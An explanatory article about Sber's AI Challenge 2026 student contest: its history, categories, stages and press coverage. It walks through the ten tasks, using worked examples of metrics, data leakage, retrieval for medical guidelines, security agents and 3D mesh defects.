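# The AI Challenge 2026 student contest and its awards in Moscow

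## What is the AI Challenge, and how does an entrant reach a prize?

The AI Challenge is an annual international contest in artificial intelligence for school and university students. Sber, the Russian bank and technology company better known abroad as Sberbank, organises it with the AI Alliance, an association of Russian companies that develop or use AI. Companies and research institutes set the tasks. Entrants work on one of them over the summer and part of the autumn, and the best receive cash prizes at AI Journey, Sber's annual AI conference in Moscow.

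The winners of the 2026 season, 12 teams and 16 students who had entered alone, received their awards at that conference, almost certainly on Saturday, 28 November. Sber's account of the ceremony, which appeared in В городе N's *Нижегородцы приняли участие в конкурсе AI Challenge 2026* (2026), a news item from Nizhny Novgorod, names the conference but not the day, so the date is inferred from the timing of the reports. *16 тысяч школьников и студентов из 95 стран* (2026), in the teachers' newspaper Учительская газета, went online at 17:37 Moscow time on 28 November, and Девятова (2026) reported the awards the same day in *Таланты со всего мира. В Москве наградили победителей AI Challenge 2026*. The evening before, Осипов (2026) published *AI Journey. Итог дня*, a round-up of the conference's second day whose headline mentioned prizes for teachers, sovereign AI and a ballet of robots, but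 not the student contest.

In its press release, Sber also does not identify who handed over the prizes. It quotes Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, but the quotation does not show that he was on stage.

That gap is typical, because nearly all the public information about the contest comes from Sber's press service. Metro's *Конкурс AI Challenge 2026 объединил ещё больше молодых ИИ-талантов со всего мира* (2026) matches the Nizhny Novgorod item almost word for word and appears in the newspaper's section for partners' press releases. АПИ-Урал's *Школьники из Свердловской области стали победителями конкурса по искусственному интеллекту AI Challenge*, about winners from the Urals, is labelled at the end as Sberbank advertising. Several articles that agree therefore count as only one source, the organiser. The students' own accounts add some detail, though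 Sber chose which students to quote.

AI Journey is much bigger than the contest. In 2026 it ran from 26 to 28 November, with a day each for society, business and science, according to the programme in Актуальные комментарии's *Международная конференция по искусственному интеллекту AI Journey 2026* (2026). Осипов reported in October, in *Тренды ИИ-индустрии. Названы новые даты проведения AI Journey 2026* (2026), that the organisers planned the first day as an online event and, for the first time, opened the other two to anyone who registered. Shortly before the event, President Vladimir Putin's spokesman told journalists that Putin takes part every year, as Кашеварова reported in *Путин примет участие в конференции "Сбера" по ИИ* (2026).

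Sber also runs the AI Journey Contest, which is named after the conference and is for adult specialists. The two contests are easy to confuse, especially since news about both comes out in the same week or so. Ведомости's *Разработчик НИУ ВШЭ занял призовые места в международном конкурсе AI Journey Contest* (2026), a press release of 3 December about a developer at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, concerns the adult contest.

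### From junior contest to AI Challenge

The contest started in 2021 as the Artificial Intelligence International Junior Contest. Its first season had a qualifying round, open until 1 July, with problems on face recognition and on cause and effect in sentences. Entrants who passed formed teams and took on harder tasks from technology companies in ten areas. The best teams competed for places in a final in Moscow at the end of the year. The prize fund was 10 million rubles, according to Finextra's *Sberbank invites kids to participate in international AI contest*, a Sberbank release on a financial news site. In the release, Marina Rakova, a vice-president of the bank, promised that the qualifying tasks needed no special training or equipment.

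The shorter name was in use by 2023. Минобрнауки Дагестана's *Международный конкурс по искусственному интеллекту для молодёжи*, a notice for the following season from the education ministry of Dagestan in the Russian Caucasus, credits two winners of "AI Challenge 2023" with helping to write one of the new tasks. By April 2024 the name had also appeared in the foreign press, in IT News Africa's *Sber Welcoming Entries for the Global Kids’ AI Competition* (2024). The contest's web address still contains the initials of the old name.

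In 2024 the contest was still for under-18s, and much of it required little technical knowledge. The Dagestan notice lists 16 tasks on three tracks. Beginners, up to the age of 13, needed only school-level mathematics and computing, and the organisers promised to teach them programming along the way. Older pupils who knew some AI formed teams on the Researchers track. The third track, Creative, required no programming. Its entrants used AI tools to make music, videos, 3D scenes and merchandise designs.

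A year later, the Creative track was gone. Artificial Intelligence Alliance's *The AI Challenge brought together young AI enthusiasts from around the world* (2025), which announced that season's results, lists the same three categories as in 2026 (Beginners, School Students and University Students) and describes the admission of college and university students up to the age of 25 as new that year. By 2026, even Beginners needed some programming and machine learning before starting. The contest had become more technical and opened to older students, so a 2026 winner went through a rather different competition from the one Rakova described.

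### How a machine-learning contest works

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples, rather than a person writing the rule as in ordinary programming. A machine learning contest has to test whether the rule holds for cases that were not among the examples, and most contests do this in roughly the same way.

In an imaginary spam-detection contest, the organisers collect 1,100 messages and pay people to label each one as spam or ordinary mail. They give entrants 1,000 of the messages with their labels as training data, and the other 100 without labels as the hidden test set. An entrant trains a model on the 1,000, uses it to label the 100 and uploads the answers as a submission. Alternatively, entrants never see the test messages and upload a program for the organisers to run on them. A computer then compares the answers with the true labels, calculates a score using a fixed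 formula, called the metric, and ranks the entrant on a leaderboard.

To see why the choice of metric matters, suppose that 10 of the 100 hidden messages are spam and three entrants submit the following.

| Entrant | Messages flagged | Flags that were right | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| B | 15 | 8 | 91% | 0.64 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 93% | 0.63 |

Accuracy is the share of all 100 answers that are right. Entrant A's useless filter flags nothing but still reaches 90%, because 90 of the messages are ordinary mail. A common remedy is the F1 score, which is twice the number of right flags, divided by the total number of flags plus the number of real spam messages. B gets 16/25 = 0.64 and C gets 12/19 = 0.63, so B wins on F1 even though C wins on accuracy.

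Luck also affects scores, especially when entrants may submit many times. On a test set of 100 messages, the score of a model whose true accuracy is 90% has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Somebody who uploads 20 such models that make independent mistakes can expect the best of them to score about 95%, and so can rise on the leaderboard without building a better model. One person's submissions usually resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller. Organisers often guard against this by splitting the hidden test set, using one part for the leaderboard during the contest and the other for the final ranking.

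A second danger is data leakage, where something in the contest data reveals the answers but would be absent in real use. If the organisers had saved all the spam at the end of the file, a model could learn to flag the last messages and top the leaderboard without learning to recognise spam. АПИ-Урал reported that while working on his task, one of the 2026 prizewinners, 17-year-old Egor Pokroev from Yekaterinburg, found a leak that was far from obvious.

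Entrants to the AI Challenge uploaded more than 44,000 solutions in 2026, by Sber's count, and past winners describe making many attempts to raise their scores. In the Artificial Intelligence Alliance's *Real-world case studies, fierce competition, and young AI talent* (2026), the announcement that opened the season, Diana Komarova, a 2025 winner, recalled trying to get the highest score possible, and Georgy Bogdanov, who won as a Beginner, said there were enough attempts to reach an excellent result by trial and error.

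For one task in 2026, Ivan Kiselev, a contestant whom В городе N quoted, had to build a system that would help a language model (an AI system trained on text that can read, write and follow instructions) with information security. His team had few sample problems to practise on. The organisers hid the test examples and also did not say in advance which language model they would plug into the system, so the team had to look for methods that would work with any model.

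### Choosing a category and a task

An entrant in 2026 first had to find the right category. The table combines the conditions the AI Alliance published in May with the division of tasks given in *Шанс для молодых IT-талантов* (2026), a feature on the St Petersburg news site Фонтанка.ру.

| Category | Age limit | Format | Tasks to choose from | Skills required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 13 | individual | 2 | basic Python, basics of classical machine learning |
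| School Students | 18 | individual or team | 4 | use of AI, confident programming, machine learning, basics of deep learning |
| University Students | 25 | individual or team | 4 | strong grasp of AI and classical machine learning |

Most people in the field use the programming language Python. Classical machine learning covers older methods, such as decision trees, that work well on tables of figures. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, and modern work on images and text depends on it. The conditions call for deep learning from school pupils but do not mention it for university students. Presumably the organisers assumed university students would know it, since their tasks included finding defects in 3D models and detecting faked images.

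Entrants choose from two or four of the ten tasks, depending on their category, although Sber usually says they pick one of ten. Beginners chose between a system for handling citizens' enquiries and an assistant for mathematics teachers. Under this division, they could not try the harder problems.

The category boundaries are not entirely clear either. The AI Alliance gives the age limit for Beginners as 13 inclusive, as does Astana Hub's *The international Artificial Intelligence Competition for Children and Youth*, a notice for entrants in Kazakhstan. Фонтанка.ру reports that the category is open to pupils up to and including grade 8. Many Russian eighth-graders are 14 and would qualify only under the grade limit. The known winners do not show which limit applied. Egor Kulakov, who took second place among the Beginners, is 13 and in grade 8, so he qualifies under both. The two older categories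 also overlap, because both admit students of colleges, which in Russia teach vocational courses to teenagers who have left general school. A 17-year-old at a college therefore seems to have had a choice between them.

### Alone or in a team

Entrants in the two older categories could also choose to compete alone or in a team of two to four. Individuals worked on the machine-learning problem itself, while teams had to develop their solution into a prototype, a first working version of a product that people could try. In the spam example, an individual could stop at a model with a good score, but a team would also need a program that fetches the mail, runs the model and shows the user what it has filtered.

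An entrant can win a prize in an unfamiliar subject by learning what it requires over the summer. Kirill Korenkov from St Petersburg, who won first place in the task on 3D models, had hardly worked with them before. He knew some machine learning, and during the contest he learned to combine several models and to use DINOv2, a ready-made neural network that turns pictures into numerical descriptions. He told Metro that he had entered alone to see how far he could get by himself.

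### From the qualifying stage to the final

Registration closed on 15 September. All entrants in every category had to solve individual qualifying tasks, even if they planned to compete in a team. The qualifying stage ran from 1 June to 15 September, and entrants also formed their teams during this stage. They worked on their chosen task in the main stage, which ran from 1 July to 17 September.

These dates overlap by eleven weeks, probably because entrants could start the main stage as soon as they had solved the qualifying tasks. Somebody who solved them in June had the whole main stage, eleven weeks and two days, to work on the real problem, while somebody who registered on the last day had two days. With many attempts allowed, starting early must have been a big advantage.

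Some entrants fail to qualify. Dmitry Chekhlov, a 16-year-old from Novosibirsk whom Фонтанка.ру interviewed, did not qualify when he first entered, two years before the 2026 contest. He came close to a prize in 2025, then moved from his school's chemistry and biology class to an IT class. In 2026 he entered for the third time, with a task on reading the floor area of a flat from a picture of its plan.

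The final took place from 12 to 26 October. Finalists continued with the same task, which the organisers made harder. According to Astana Hub, all finalists refined their solutions into a prototype during these two weeks, but according to Sber's account of the season and the Фонтанка.ру feature, only the teams did. The second version is more plausible, since otherwise the two formats would hardly differ by the end. Komarova recalled taking her laptop on a trip during the 2025 final and working on the task in every free moment.

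The number of entrants who reached the final is missing from Sber's account, and so is the score that they needed to get there.

### Defending the solution

Besides earning a high score, Kiselev had to defend his team's work before the organisers. The team described its experiments, showed graphs, discussed the results and answered questions, in what he called practically a scientific presentation. Kiselev, a 24-year-old master's student at Innopolis University who already solves business problems at work, liked this part of the contest.

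At a defence, the organisers can ask about things a leaderboard doesn't show, such as why a team chose one method over another, whether its result would hold up if the data changed, and whether the team understands the program it uploaded. They could also use the defence to catch a solution that scored well because of a leak.

It is less certain how many finalists had to defend their work in 2026. According to the timetable in the Минобрнауки Дагестана notice, all finalists did so twice in 2024. They defended their work online before experts in the semi-final and again in the final, online if they had entered alone and in person in Moscow if they were in a team. Fyodor Stepin, a Beginner in 2025, said in the AI Alliance's announcement that the contest had taught him to present his work from a technical point of view, which hints at a defence that year too. Kiselev's account of 2026 comes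 from a team member. Defences have therefore been held for at least three seasons and probably extend to individuals and the youngest entrants, but the published conditions for 2026 describe the final without mentioning one.

Finalists were invited to the ceremony in Moscow, where the organisers planned to announce the results and hand out the prizes. Entrants did not need to come first to win a prize. АПИ-Урал counts Kulakov, who came second, among the winners, along with Pokroev and another Yekaterinburg pupil, who both came third. Prizes ranged from 50,000 rubles for a Beginner to 1.5 million in the top category, according to АПИ-Урал's *Сбер приглашает школьников и студентов на конкурс по ИИ с крупными призами*, which is also Sberbank advertising.

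### What the announcements leave out about judging

An entrant's route is fairly well documented up to the choice of winners. The announcements by Sber, the AI Alliance and Astana Hub include no metric for any of the ten tasks, no limit on the number of submissions, and no information on whether the organisers split the hidden test set. They also omit the judges' names and how a prototype earns points. The most important omission is how a leaderboard score and a defence combine into one result. If the defence only confirms the ranking, the prizes go to the best models, but if it carries half the weight, a team with the fourth-best model and a very good presentation could win.

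Such rules would belong on the contest's own website, where entrants register and receive their tasks. Contestants must have known at least the metric, since they could not have spent a summer improving their scores without it. The press coverage, however, does not define "first place". By contrast, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a yearly contest for national teams of secondary-school students, has a public document. IOAI's *Contest Rules* sets out the criteria for medals, trophies and certificates, along with the rules for publishing results.

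## What did the tasks on text and software ask?

Five of the ten tasks in 2026 dealt with text or software. Sber presented them on 1 July in an advertisement in В городе N, and later articles added some detail.

| Set by | Category | What goes in | What must come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VK, a social media company | School Students | a user's complaint about content or about another user | whether the complaint is justified |
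| Sberbank's health industry centre | School Students | a medical record and clinical guidelines | the parts of the guidelines that a language model needs to check the record |
| Rostelecom, a telecoms company | Beginners | a citizen's letter to a public body | its topic, its type and the sender's details |
| T-Bank and T-Education, an online bank and its education project | Beginners | a pupil's solution to a maths problem | the mistakes, with explanations |
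| AIRI, an AI research institute in Moscow | University Students | a computer security exercise | hidden data, or a flaw found and repaired |

The announcements describe each task in only a sentence or two and do not include the winners' solutions. The table's input and output for the health centre's task are partly guessed from its title. The usual techniques for such problems are well known, though, and most entrants probably started with them.

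### Sorting complaints for VK

In the Validator task, VK, which runs Russia's largest social network, asked school pupils for a model that makes a preliminary assessment of complaints about posts or users. Moderators decide whether each complaint is justified, and many are not, for instance because somebody has reported a post that they merely disagree with. The aim was to process complaints faster and direct the moderators' attention better, so VK seems to have wanted a tool for sorting the queue, with people still making the decisions. Validator was one of the three tasks that attracted the most solutions, according to Sber's account of the season in В городе N.

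Suppose moderators have judged 1,000 complaints and found 200 of them justified. A model flags 220 as justified, 160 of them correctly, so it misses 40 justified complaints and wrongly flags 60 others.

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 160/220 = 0.73. Recall is the share of justified complaints that the model found, 160/200 = 0.80. The F1 score from the spam example is the harmonic mean of the two, here 2 × 0.73 × 0.80 / (0.73 + 0.80) = 0.76. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a model can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. If it flagged all 1,000 complaints, its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.2. The ordinary average of those is 0.6, but the F1 is 0.33.

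The model's accuracy is 0.90, since it was right about 160 justified complaints and 740 unjustified ones. A model that rejected every complaint, like the spam filter that flagged nothing, would still score 0.80.

Most models give each complaint a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as justified. Moving the threshold changes all the figures, even though the model stays the same. In the example, the results might look like this:

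| Threshold | Flagged | Right | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 105 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Medium | 220 | 160 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Low | 400 | 190 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The low threshold has the worst F1 and a lower accuracy than the program that rejects everything. VK might still prefer the low threshold, because moderators would read 400 complaints instead of 1,000 and miss only 10 of the 200 justified ones. If VK wanted to hide posts without human review, the high threshold would probably be better, because it produces only 15 wrong flags.

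An entrant therefore needs to know the metric before choosing a threshold. Organisers can remove the need for a threshold by scoring how well a model ranks the complaints. A common metric for this is ROC AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen justified complaint a higher score than a randomly chosen unjustified one. Random guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.

A contestant building such a model usually starts by turning each complaint into a row of numbers. Useful columns might include the reason the user selected, how many other people reported the same post, and how often moderators had agreed with the user's earlier complaints. Gradient boosting, a popular method for tables like this, builds hundreds of small decision trees one after another. The first tree makes a rough prediction, and each later tree corrects some of the remaining errors. If the data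 include the text of the post, a neural network can convert it into more columns.

The contestant also holds back part of the training data to test the model at home. The most recent complaints are the best ones to hold back, because in real use the model will always process complaints newer than its training data.

### A leak in the complaint data

The data leak that the prizewinner Egor Pokroev found was in this task. АПИ-Урал did not describe the leak, and it is unclear whether he reported it to the organisers, avoided it or used it to raise his score.

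Complaint data can leak the correct answer in several ways. For example, if moderators delete posts after upholding complaints, and the company exports the data later, many of those posts will be missing their text. A model can then learn that missing text means a justified complaint. This works well in the contest but fails in real use, where the model has to assess a complaint before moderators delete the post.

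Repeated complaints cause a subtler leak. Suppose 50 people report the same post, and the organisers put 40 of the complaints in the training data and 10 in the hidden test set. A model can then match the post to one it was trained on and copy the answer, without learning what makes a complaint justified. Keeping all complaints about a post in the same set prevents this.

In the example above, suppose the text is missing for 100 of the 200 justified complaints and for no unjustified ones. A model that learns this pattern gets all 100 right, and if it still finds 80 of the other 100 justified complaints, its recall rises from 0.80 to 0.90. This gain disappears on new complaints. Recall may even fall below 0.80, because training did little to make the model learn anything else from the complaints with missing text.

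Contestants often find leaks by looking for results that are too good. One check is to train a model on each column separately. If a single column that should hardly matter, such as the complaint's number in the file, predicts the answer well, something is probably wrong. Another is to compare a random split with a split by date, since a large drop on the newer complaints can mean that the model was relying on duplicates. (It can also mean that users have started complaining about different things.)

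Pokroev told АПИ-Урал that the entrants received real datasets, which made the work feel like solving a problem for a business. Real data are especially prone to leaks because a company's systems also record what happened after each decision. Anyone building such a model for a company has to look for the same faults, so the ability to find one is useful regardless of how it affected his ranking.

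### Choosing what a model reads about medicine

Sberbank's health industry centre wanted a more efficient way to check medical documents against clinical guidelines, which set out how doctors should diagnose and treat a disease. A single guideline can run to more than a hundred pages, and a patient with three illnesses may need three. This task was also among the three with the most solutions.

В городе N gives the full title, which translates as "Optimising LLM context for assessing medical protocols". LLM stands for large language model, and the context is all the text the model is given when it answers. In Russia, a "protocol" is often the record a doctor writes after examining a patient, so the model probably had to compare such a record with the guidelines, while the entrants worked on choosing which passages to give it.

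Many current language models could read a whole guideline at once. But reading 60,000 words instead of 3,000 costs roughly 20 times as much per record, which becomes expensive when checking records in bulk. Models can also miss details in long texts or confuse them, for example by mixing up the doses for adults and children.

The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. The program first splits the guideline into passages. A 60,000-word guideline yields about 240 passages of 300 words each if neighbouring passages overlap by 50 words. With a limit of 3,000 words, the program can show the model ten of them.

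Where the text is cut matters a lot, because a cut can separate a rule from its exception. For example, a guideline may advise starting most patients with high blood pressure on two drugs, but frail elderly patients on one. If the model sees only the rule, it may wrongly report a doctor who gave an 85-year-old a single drug. Overlap between passages helps when the exception is in the next sentence, but not when it is two pages later. Many developers therefore split texts by section and put the section's heading at the top of every passage.

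Researchers are also studying how best to prepare Russian guidelines for language models. In *Modular Adaptation of Regulatory Medical Texts*, Frolov, Ermolaeva and colleagues randomly divided 45 clinical scenarios on high blood pressure in adults, written by practising physicians, into three groups. For one group, the language model used a version of the guideline that the researchers had adapted into modules, and for another it used the full original text. The pilot was small, with about 15 scenarios in each group, so a difference of 12 good answers to 9 could easily be luck. Running every scenario with every version of the text would have been a stronger test, because no version could then have been given easier scenarios.

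Next, the program must find the right passages. Keyword search looks for words that the record and the passage share, and gives more weight to rare ones, such as the name of a drug. It can miss a passage on "hypertension" if the doctor wrote "high blood pressure". Alternatively, a neural network can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings work well with synonyms, but they can be too similar for passages that differ only in a dose or the word "not".

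Because the two methods make different mistakes, developers often combine them. One simple formula gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each search and adds them up. A passage that comes 1st in one search and 30th in the other gets 1/61 + 1/90 ≈ 0.028. A passage that comes 5th in both gets 2/65 ≈ 0.031, so it ranks higher. A second, slower model can then process the record together with each of the top 50 or so passages to improve their order.

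Finally, the program fills the available space with passages. Taking the ten highest-ranked ones isn't always best, because if six of them repeat the same advice about one drug, they take the place of the passage about another drug the patient is taking. A common remedy is to lower a passage's score when it resembles one the program has already chosen.

A medical record is hard to use as a search query because it covers many things at once and omits what the doctor forgot. Suppose the guideline requires a kidney test for every new patient with high blood pressure, and the doctor did not order one. The record may not mention kidneys, so a search based on its wording can miss the passage that would reveal the mistake. It is safer to search by diagnosis as well, for example for all the tests a newly diagnosed patient needs.

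Errors also compound from one step to the next. If checking a record takes three passages and the program finds each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. If the language model then judges correctly in 95% of those cases, the whole process works for only 69% of records. An entrant who sees only the final score can't tell which part to improve. If somebody with medical knowledge marks the necessary passages for a few dozen records, the entrant can measure the search on its own. Its recall is the share of necessary passages that it found, and its precision is the share of chosen passages that were necessary. As with VK's complaints, choosing more passages tends to raise recall and lower precision.

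The 2025 Danish championship in AI also had a healthcare problem of this type. In *Danish National Championship in AI*, the contestant marcrulo explained that entrants had to host their own systems, and that the organisers sent these systems inputs with a limit on the response time. A time limit makes the slower second ranking harder to use. Contestants could test their systems repeatedly on a validation leaderboard but had only one attempt at the final evaluation, and marcrulo warned that they could fit a solution too closely to the leaderboard. If Sber's health centre used a similar arrangement, an entrant who had tried 40 passage lengths and kept the one that happened to score best would have lost some points in the final evaluation.

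### Handling letters to officials

Rostelecom's task for Beginners had three parts, according to Время's *Школьники автоматизируют обработку обращений граждан на AI Challenge* (2026). The program had to determine a letter's topic, such as housing and utilities, transport, social support or consumer protection. It also had to recognise whether the letter was a complaint, an application or a proposal, and extract information about the sender, including contact details.

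A beginner can handle the first two parts with classical machine learning. The program counts the words in each letter, and a method such as logistic regression learns how strongly each word is associated with each topic. For example, "radiator" would get a high weight for housing and "bus" for transport. A ready-made language model can do the same job from written instructions, with few or no labelled examples, but it costs more to run.

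Some letters fit more than one label. If a woman writes that her heating has been off for a week and asks for a lower bill, the topic could be housing or consumer protection, and the letter is both a complaint and an application. The labellers had to choose one label or allow several, and entrants have to learn the labellers' habits from the examples.

Phone numbers and email addresses follow fixed patterns, so a few lines of code can find most of them. Names are harder because a letter may mention a neighbour and an official as well as the sender, and the program has to work out which of them wrote it.

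The entrants worked with model documents that followed the logic of real procedures. Rostelecom gave no reason for this in its description, but real letters to officials contain names, addresses and often details of illness or debt, which a company could hardly give to children around the world. Invented letters are usually tidier than real ones, so a program that scores well on them might struggle with spelling mistakes, or with a sender who describes three problems at once and doesn't state the main one until the second page.

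In later coverage, the task is much more than sorting letters and again involves retrieval. According to АПИ-Урал, Egor Kulakov, the 13-year-old who won a prize for it, built a system that helps answer citizens' enquiries automatically by finding the necessary information in documents. The July announcement covered only the main stage, and the organisers made the tasks harder for the final, so they may have added the question-answering part then. Alternatively, one of the articles may have simplified the task.

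### Finding the mistake in a pupil's working

The other task for Beginners, from T-Bank and T-Education, was to build an assistant for mathematics teachers. It had to find and explain errors in pupils' solutions so that teachers could check work faster. The announcement does not specify whether the solutions were typed or photographed. Photographs would make the task much harder, since the program would first have to read handwriting.

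Checking the final answer is easy but doesn't help a teacher much. Suppose a pupil solves 3(x − 2) = 12 like this:

1. 3(x − 2) = 12
2. 3x − 2 = 12
3. 3x = 14
4. x = 14/3

The pupil's answer is wrong, since the correct one is 6. But lines 3 and 4 follow correctly from line 2, so the pupil has made only one mistake. A program can find it by solving each line separately. Line 1 has the solution 6, while lines 2, 3 and 4 all have the solution 14/3, so the mistake must be in the step from line 1 to line 2.

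This check is reliable for simple equations, and free software can do the algebra. But it can't explain the mistake, and it doesn't work for word problems or geometry, where much of the reasoning is in sentences. A language model can handle those. An entrant might give it the problem, a correct solution and the pupil's work, and ask for the first wrong step and a short explanation. In the example, a good explanation would be that the pupil multiplied x by 3 but forgot to multiply the 2.

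Current language models can solve school algebra easily. They are more likely to go wrong when checking a pupil's work, by marking an unusual but correct method as an error or by accepting a correct answer reached through two mistakes that cancel out. Combining a language model with algebra software helps with equations, because the software can check the model's output.

Explanations are also hard to score automatically. A computer can compare the line number of a mistake with a teacher's label, but many different sentences can explain the same mistake well. Organisers of such a task can have people or another language model grade the explanations, or they can score only the location and type of the error.

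### A security agent for an unknown language model

AIRI gave university students a more open-ended task, to build a general-purpose AI agent for cybersecurity. An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions as well as answer questions. The students' agents had to analyse code, look for vulnerabilities and solve practical exercises without human help. Ivan Kiselev, a master's student whose team worked on the task, told В городе N that the exercises included finding hidden data, detecting flaws in code and repairing them.

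The task appealed to entrants who wanted to try something new, including Nika Smirnova, an 18-year-old winner from 2025. She chose it for her first season among the university students, Фонтанка.ру reported. Her first task in the contest, two seasons earlier, had been to build a recommendation system that analyzed the tone of course reviews.

An agent usually works in a loop. The program gives the language model a description of the exercise and a list of tools, such as one that opens a file and one that runs the code's tests. The model chooses a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model has an answer or time runs out. The team does not have to train the model, but it writes the instructions, selects the tools, and decides how much of the earlier results to keep in the context and how to check an answer before submitting it. For a repair, for example,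 the agent should confirm that the flaw is gone and the rest of the program still works.

Teams don't know which language model the organisers will use and have only a few sample exercises, so it is harder to succeed with a narrow solution. Suppose one team tunes its instructions to a particular model and solves 80% of the exercises with that model, but only 30% with any other. A second team's simpler method solves 60% with every model it tries. If the organisers use a different model from the first team's, the second team wins. The sensible strategy is to test each idea on several models and keep those that help with all of them.

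The shortage of examples makes such testing difficult. If a team has only ten exercises, an agent that solves half of such exercises on average will solve seven or more about one time in six. A team that tries a dozen versions will probably see at least one result that good by luck alone, so it needs other grounds for choosing a method, such as a reason to expect it to work on new exercises.

The organisers have not announced the details that determine how much generality the task tested. If they ran every agent with only one language model, a high score shows only that the agent worked with one unfamiliar model, which is less than "universal" suggests. If that model was very strong, it might have solved most of the exercises with hardly any help, so careful and careless teams would have scored about the same. Running the same model with a minimal agent would show how much each team's work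 added.

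## What did the tasks on images, 3D models and quantum computing ask?

The other five tasks covered pictures, three-dimensional objects and quantum computing. University students could choose from three of them and school pupils from two.

| Set by | Category | What goes in | What must come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sber AI, the bank's AI development team | University Students | a digital 3D model | its errors and defects |
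| DOM.RF Technologies, part of a state-controlled housing company | School Students | a flat's floor plan and its listing | the flat's area, and whether the two agree |
| Central University, a private university in Moscow | School Students | pieces of a damaged picture | the original picture |
| MWS AI, an AI developer, and VisionLabs, a face-recognition company | University Students | an image | whether somebody has altered it with AI |
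| Russian Quantum Center, a research institute | University Students | not announced | a model that speeds up quantum algorithms |

The inputs and outputs are again partly guesses based on Sber's July advertisement in В городе N. The advertisement lists deep learning among the skills for university students, though the AI Alliance's conditions in May had left it out.

### Broken 3D models

For Sber AI's task, "3D Mesh Quality Control", entrants had to build a system that automatically finds defects in 3D models. It was among the three tasks that attracted the most solutions, along with those from VK and the health industry centre.

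Computers usually store a 3D object as a mesh, which is a list of points, each with three coordinates, and a list of triangles with those points as corners. The triangles together form the object's surface. A mesh often also has a texture, a flat picture that wraps around the surface and gives it colour.

A cube needs 8 points and 12 triangles, two for each face. The triangles have 36 sides in total, and two triangles meet at every edge, so there are 18 edges. If one triangle is missing, three edges have a triangle on only one side. A program can find this hole by counting the triangles at each edge, without AI.

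Other defects need other checks:

| Defect | What is wrong | How a program can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hole | triangles are missing | an edge has only one triangle |
| Non-manifold edge | three or more triangles meet at one edge | count the triangles at each edge |
| Degenerate triangle | all three corners lie on one line | its area is zero |
| Flipped triangle | its front faces into the object | its corners run in the wrong order compared with its neighbours' |
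| Fold | the surface doubles back on itself | neighbouring triangles meet at an extreme angle |
| Crack in the texture | the colours have a gap or a visible seam | inspect pictures of the object |
| Wrong shape | a chair has three legs and a gap where the fourth should be | requires knowledge of chairs |

The free design program FreeCAD already does some of this. Its manual page *Mesh Evaluation* describes a command that checks a mesh for non-manifold points, folds and triangles with zero area, and can also repair it.

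But a mesh can fail such checks and still be fine. If a designer models a curtain as a single sheet, each outer edge belongs to only one triangle, just like the edges around a hole. The three-legged chair, however, can pass every geometric check. A model trained on examples labelled by people could in principle handle both cases, which is presumably why Sber AI wanted machine learning here.

Separating good meshes from bad ones first requires deciding what counts as a defect. In *Analysis of Objective 3D Mesh Quality Metrics for Cultural Heritage*, Ferrarotti, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) evaluated ways of scoring 3D models of historic sites and artworks, and noted that the field still lacks a standard approach. Some of the metrics they examined compare a mesh with a perfect original. Others don't need one, so they are more useful for a large collection of downloaded or AI-generated objects,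 which usually have no perfect original. The descriptions of Sber's task don't specify whether entrants only had to separate good meshes from bad ones or also had to name and locate each defect.

### How a defect spoils training data

Sber said it wanted to improve the data used to train AI systems. A broken mesh can spoil that data.

Some systems learn the shape of an object from many points in space, each labelled as inside or outside it. To label a point, a program can draw a straight line from it and count how often the line crosses the surface. If the count is odd, the point is inside. From the centre of an intact cube, the line crosses the surface once. If the cube has a hole and the line leaves through it, the count is zero, so the program wrongly labels the centre as outside and the system learns from that wrong label.

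Many programs save time by drawing only the front of each triangle, so a flipped triangle leaves a gap in the picture. A system that generates new objects can also learn to reproduce the defects in its training data, because they aren't marked as mistakes.

It is harder to say how much this matters in practice, and Sber has given no figures. Tan and Liu (2026), who study the automatic repair of 3D models, write that a model's quality directly affects processing, assembly and product performance. But they are writing about manufacturing, where one gap can ruin a part, while an AI system that learns from a million objects may cope with quite a few flawed ones.

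Cleaning the data also removes good meshes. Suppose 50,000 of a million meshes are defective, and a detector has a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5. It flags 80,000 meshes, half of them wrongly. Deleting them all leaves 920,000 meshes, of which 10,000 are defective, so the share of bad ones falls from 5% to 1.1%. It also removes 40,000 good meshes, about 4% of the good ones. That seems acceptable if the losses are random. But if the detector mostly rejects plants because it mistakes thin leaves for loose fragments, a system trained on the rest will be bad at plants.

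### Finding defects in pictures or in the geometry

A program can inspect a mesh by placing virtual cameras around the object, say 12 at intervals of 30 degrees, and running an ordinary image network on the pictures to find defects. Entrants who already know how to classify photographs can start this way without learning much geometry.

Small defects are hard to detect at low image resolution. If a statue 2 metres tall has a crack 1 centimetre wide, the crack is about one pixel wide in a picture 224 pixels high, a common input size for image networks. Zooming in five times makes the crack about five pixels wide, but covering the same surface then takes about 25 times as many pictures. The cameras also can't capture anything inside the object.

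Still, pictures can reveal cracks. *Perceptual Crack Detection for Rendered 3D Textured Meshes* (2024) presents a method for marking cracks in pictures of a mesh. Adding these marks to older measures of image quality made those measures much better at predicting the quality that people perceive. The result covers only one type of defect, and the cracks that annoy viewers may not be the ones that cause harm in training data.

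The alternative is to give a network the geometry itself. A common method scatters points over the surface and passes their coordinates to a network designed for point clouds. This keeps the overall shape but easily loses small holes. With 2,000 points, a hole that takes up 0.1% of the surface leaves only about two points missing, too few to notice. A graph neural network avoids this by working on the mesh's own points and edges. In each round, every point receives information from its direct neighbours, so after five rounds it has information from up to five edges away. Tan and Liu use this type of network in their repair system.

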